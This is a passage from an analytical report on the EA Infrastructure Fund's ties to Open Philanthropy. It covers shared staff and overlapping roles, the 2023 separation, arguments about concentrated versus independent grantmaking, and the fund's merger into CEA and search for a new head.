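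The EAIF's own outreach also led to applications, as Open Philanthropy's withdrawal had. The EAIF contacted promising applicants directly and ran a workshop at a conference, which together took less than a week of one person's time. These efforts persuaded the founder of Ark Philanthropy, the donor-advice start-up that received $280,265, to apply. Other applications were unrelated to the outreach or the withdrawal, such as one from Rethink Wellbeing, which received $50,000 for a mental health programme.

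The EAIF expected to give about $1.4 million more in 2025 than it had in 2024. The $393,510 grant equals 28% of that increase, and the Ark grant another 20%. The fund has not published a total for organisations that had lost Open Philanthropy's support, so their share could be larger. According to Besceli's figures, the average grant doubled from about $35,000 in 2024, so the growth came from larger grants.

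The fund's balance fell from $3.3 million in November 2024 to $1.3 million a year later because donations did not keep up with grants. It approved roughly $2.7 million in grants over that period, which implies that it took in only about $0.7 million. The EAIF said in May that it had raised its funding bar only slightly, but it could not go on spending its reserves at that rate for long. The $393,510 grant was about 14% of a year's grants for the EAIF, but would have been less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy's community growth team committed in 2021.

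## Shared staff and the concentration of decisions

Open Philanthropy staff also helped run EA Funds. The first was Nick Beckstead, Zabel's predecessor in Open Philanthropy's work on the EA community. He managed the LTFF and the EA Community Fund, which later became the EAIF. He agreed to give up both after a final set of grants in July 2018, and explained why in a statement published by the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018).

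The plan had been for Beckstead to make grants that he wanted to make but couldn't through Open Philanthropy, without spending much extra time. He found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's spending in the same areas grew quickly. The main thing he couldn't do at work was increase the size of his grants, and he said this was a large part of why he used the two funds as he did. He could have searched for more unusual projects, but he thought he would do more good by spending that time on his main job.

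Beckstead wanted successors who had no other way to make most of their grants. He thought they would have more reason to give the funds proper attention and would bring a wider range of perspectives to grantmaking. CEA had come to a similar view. It had assumed that managers from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell would easily find good grants that their employers were reluctant to make, but this didn't always happen. CEA also worried that drawing managers only from these two organisations narrowed the viewpoints behind the community's funding. It replaced the single managers with committees, which Beckstead continued to advise.

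### The overlapping posts of 2021 to 2023

Within three years the two funders shared staff again. Beckstead had come to EA Funds from Open Philanthropy, but this time Open Philanthropy hired people who already chaired funds. calebp described these links when he announced the 2023 separation.

| Person | Role at EA Funds | Role at Open Philanthropy | Time in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asya Bergal | Chair of the LTFF from February 2021 | Joined Zabel's team in April 2021 | About two and a half years |
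| Max Daniel | Chair of the EAIF from mid-2021 | Joined Zabel's team in November 2022 | About nine months |
| Claire Zabel | Adviser to the head of EA Funds, as a board member of Effective Ventures | Led the team and supervised Bergal and Daniel | Until August 2023 |

Zabel met Parikh regularly throughout his time as head of EA Funds and advised him on strategy and day-to-day matters. She also managed both chairs in their main jobs and led a team that paid for much of the same kind of work.

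This gave her many ways to influence the EAIF, but not control of its grants. Daniel and Bergal did their fund work as volunteers, and several managers could vote on each grant. Parikh wrote that Open Philanthropy as an organisation had limited visibility into what EA Funds did, although the two chairs saw a great deal. The EAIF had already accepted large grants from Open Philanthropy and handed over most university groups before Daniel joined Open Philanthropy, so its dependence on that organisation can't have begun with his job there.

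Open Philanthropy could also influence decisions without asking for anything. Parikh had several conversations with fund managers who wanted to give its views more weight than he or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought necessary. Managers could keep deferring after the chairs left, especially while Open Philanthropy remained a major funder.

In the EA Infrastructure Fund's 2021 question session, Buck Shlegeris said he thought giving to the EAIF had "some counterfactual impact but not very much". Like Beckstead, he could already get money elsewhere for projects he liked, and he valued the fund mostly for the applications it received and his colleagues' second opinions. Another participant, apparently Vollmer, replied that the EAIF could still use more money even if EA research had plenty, because he wanted some of that money to go through the fund.

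Shlegeris was speaking only for himself, at a time when the managers thought longtermist projects had plenty of money. By August 2023 the EAIF expected to turn down good projects for lack of funding, which weakened his argument. But it still shows why counting funders can mislead. If the same people advise several funders, a project that one rejects may not get an independent review from the next.

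### The case against concentration

One of the EAIF's managers argued in the same session that more variation in funding decisions would be good, and that this was a reason to have more independent funders. The manager held this view tentatively and recalled that some thoughtful people disagreed.

Suppose two funders each wrongly reject a good project one time in five. Both will reject it only one time in 25 if they judge independently, but one time in five if they always agree. However, independence also makes harmful projects more likely to be funded. If each funder wrongly approves a harmful project one time in 20, the chance that at least one of two independent funders will fund it is almost one in ten.

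Which effect matters more depends on how common and how serious harmful projects are. Hutchinson was cautious because other funders couldn't cancel a harmful grant. Another participant in the session thought that 5% to 20% of applications that passed an initial screening would make the world worse. But the same person said that worries about accidental harm played little part in rejections, and that most rejected projects simply seemed unlikely to do much good. If that is right, a second independent opinion would help most applicants, but it would also give a risky minority another chance to get money they shouldn't have.

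Dependence on one funder can also affect what people are willing to say. In 2024 Jamie Harris, an EAIF manager, wrote that many projects' reliance on Open Philanthropy made their position unstable and encouraged them to defer to its views. Parikh had hoped that separation would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and thought this would be good for Open Philanthropy too.

A reader who had left EA a few years earlier told Harris that training people to think independently would not change their incentives. The reader said that with so few places to apply and no promise of renewal, people's careers depended on a handful of decisions, so they had "all the incentive to just stick to the popular narrative". The reader agreed that a wider range of funders would help but was not sure it would help enough, and planned to become financially independent of EA instead. The comment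 was about centralised funding in general and did not name Open Philanthropy.

Small funders can also make applicants reluctant to speak publicly. In a comment on the 2023 announcement, an applicant wrote that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of their decision to close AI Safety Support, and that they might "find the courage" to say more in public one day. EA Funds staff recognised the imbalance of power and didn't want to make offers so low that applicants would rather refuse them, because applicants might feel unable to say no.

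One long-time EA donor described the EAIF and LTFF in the same comments as "a slush fund for OPP/EVF to dole out to their friends", meaning Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures. The donor later added that this impression might be out of date or unfair to one of the funds. Zhang replied that most student organisers were too young and little known to be grantmakers' friends. The donor claimed to have seen a few cases of favouritism but named none. The donor also wrongly suggested that EA Funds had no safeguards against conflicts of interest, when EAIF managers recused themselves from some decisions. But recusing managers with ties to an applicant doesn't address the conflict of a chair who works for the fund's largest donor. The donor hoped that separation would improve both the funds' image and their grants.

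### The case for concentration

When the EA Infrastructure Fund passed the funding of university groups to Open Philanthropy in 2022, Daniel and Williamson accepted a greater risk of correlated mistakes because they wanted grants to fit more closely with a strategy for community building. They knew of no widespread preference for the EAIF among applicants, and they expected some applicants to prefer Open Philanthropy.

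Their argument is strongest where good decisions depend on comparing many similar projects. A team that sees most university groups can learn which kinds of organiser do well and notice gaps between programmes. Two small teams would each see less. This supports having one funder specialise in university groups, but not having its staff chair other funds as well.

The shortage of grantmakers is a better reason to share staff. Parikh found it hard to recruit fund managers, and understood that Open Philanthropy did too. Few people could practise grantmaking, and EA Funds had too few experienced grantmakers to manage newcomers. Good candidates usually had other valuable work, and some may have feared that a close association with EA would limit their careers. He expected the two chairs to be hard to replace.

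People also disagree about whether grantmakers should specialise in grantmaking. Parikh wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations, doing research or working on policy. He thought full-time grantmakers had too little contact with such work to form deep views about it, and might miss promising but unfashionable ideas. This supports giving fund managers a second job, preferably in the field they fund rather than at another funder.

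### What the 2023 separation changed

Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the separation to Parikh in early 2023 and planned it with him. A few months earlier, the FTX Future Fund, a large donor to EA and longtermist projects, had closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Parikh wrote that he and Open Philanthropy had since become more eager to build a grantmaker that was "legibly independent" of Open Philanthropy. He didn't explain the connection in detail, but the closure had removed a major alternative to Open Philanthropy, so it mattered more whether the remaining funders made their own decisions. He also hoped that separation would make each organisation less likely to be harmed by the other's actions.

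Besides the temporary donation match, the plan called for ending three working relationships. Daniel would step down as the EAIF's chair on August 2, and Bergal would step down as the LTFF's chair in October. Parikh would meet with an Effective Ventures board member who didn't work at Open Philanthropy, instead of with Zabel. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy employees had left the EAIF's leadership, according to a summary by the EA Forum Team.

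The new rule was weak, since EA Funds was only "unlikely" to let anybody chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, and Parikh did not want readers to treat this as a strong commitment. One commenter thought it really important that no Open Philanthropy staff help with the funds at all. Another pointed out that the plan still allowed them to be ordinary fund managers, though presumably only as a minority. Under the EAIF's 2021 voting system, the extra weight went to whoever investigated a grant, not to the chair, so an Open Philanthropy employee who investigated a grant would still have had two-thirds of the weight if only one colleague voted.

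The plan did not require Zabel to leave the Effective Ventures board either. According to Effective Ventures, she was also on the three-person committee that recommended Zach Robinson as CEA's chief executive. The other members were Max Dalton and Michelle Hutchinson, the former EAIF manager. They considered hundreds of candidates and used blinded work tests, and the organisation's boards unanimously accepted their recommendation. Zabel's links to these organisations therefore went beyond the advice she gave Parikh, though none of this suggests that she chose Robinson on Open Philanthropy's behalf.

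Parikh had listed a greater diversity of perspectives first among the possible benefits of separation. When a commenter asked how EA Funds would achieve this, he initially answered that it had no explicit plans to. He said EA Funds would not deliberately oppose Open Philanthropy's perspective, but would sometimes decide differently on a similar grant. It wanted to find the most cost-effective grants according to each fund's own worldview, and did not aim to represent the range of views in the community.

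The commenter replied that putting diversity at the top of the list was somewhat misleading, even if unintentionally. Parikh agreed that this was fair, withdrew the line about having no plans, and promised a fuller answer. He also said that the LTFF's managers already disagreed about which approaches to AI safety were promising. He said he would consider candidates' worldviews when hiring, but mostly wanted strong grantmaking skills and good judgement. The separation therefore allowed for different decisions but did little to ensure them.

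### The EAIF inside CEA

In mid-2025, about two years after this separation, EA Funds merged with CEA, which had long relied on Open Philanthropy's grants. Caleb and colleagues argued that EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA than on its own. EA Funds moved more than $10 million a year across several countries but had only two full-time employees, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. CEA had a growing operations team, led by a former director of internal operations at Open Philanthropy.

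The organisations' leaders acknowledged that they were giving up some decentralisation for stability and a shared strategy. They wanted EA to have more sources of funding, yet the merger might make it harder for projects that competed with CEA to get money. They also admitted that EA Funds' grantmakers might be biased towards CEA's interests, and that this bias could not be entirely removed.

The leaders offered several safeguards. Each fund's managers would continue to recommend its grants, and CEA could not move a fund's donations elsewhere or use them for its own operating costs. If a fund's staff or methods changed greatly, CEA would consider renaming it so that donors would notice. The leaders did not expect Open Philanthropy to restrict EA Funds' grants as a condition of supporting CEA.

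These promises protect donors' money better than CEA's competitors. The leaders described no separate procedure for an applicant whose project might replace a CEA programme. CEA would also review recommended grants, although the stated purpose was mainly legal and financial checks similar to those Effective Ventures had done. Competitors' best assurance is that the EAIF has a reason to fund them. The director of EA Funds wrote in 2026 that part of the EAIF's value came from supporting work that CEA would not prioritise.

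An early test of the merger came in 2026, when the LTFF's managers decided to leave and close the fund. Parikh said they had other valuable work to do and that many more funders now supported AI safety, but he also described "institutional friction" with CEA. Some of the grants that excited him most went to individuals or companies, or paid for work close to policy and advocacy. These grants could create legal or reputational risks for CEA, and over time he began to limit what he would consider. He thought CEA's tradeoff was reasonable but wanted to make a different one.

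Parikh was describing caution about risk, not favouritism towards CEA or pressure from Open Philanthropy. The effect on the EAIF is probably smaller because it makes fewer grants of this kind. Besceli listed $9,000 of the fund's $1.4 million in 2024 as individual funding. The fund could still face similar limits if it backed a project that might embarrass CEA.

The Animal Welfare Fund had a better first year in CEA. It raised about $10 million annually under full-time leadership, up from about $3 million. Its chair was already in place before the merger, so CEA's support can't explain all of the growth.

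Few people seem to have publicly criticised the relationship between the EAIF and Coefficient Giving in 2025 or 2026. The closest example concerned the LTFF's remaining money, most of which its managers planned to distribute through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Funders on the platform, including Dustin Moskovitz, choose which evaluators to trust. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, started the platform, so it waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader replied that fees were the lesser problem, since much of the money would probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it. The reader thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if people recognised it.

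### The search for a head of the EAIF

Three years after Daniel stepped down, CEA was still looking for someone to lead the EAIF full-time. It opened a search in April 2026, extended the application deadline from April 22 to May 3, and advertised the job again in the summer. No appointment appears to be public.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head for the EA Infrastructure Fund* (2026) lists the fund's position relative to other funders among the questions on which CEA wants candidates' views, so it is too early to know how the next head will deal with Coefficient Giving. CEA suggests that the EAIF matters most for communication about EA principles, research comparing causes, and small or new projects, which it thinks would often find no other support.

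The new head will have "significant autonomy" over strategy and will make grants, raise money and hire staff. A full-time post leaves little time for a second job at Coefficient Giving, so it should prevent another arrangement like Daniel's more reliably than the 2023 rule did. The post may also give one person more influence within the EAIF than any of its part-time managers had.

The head will report to Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds, who reports to Robinson, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Director, EA Funds*. Watine came from Innovations for Poverty Action, an organisation that researches ways to reduce poverty. Lowe Lundin, who leads the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, according to EA Funds. Their published biographies don't mention a job at Open Philanthropy.
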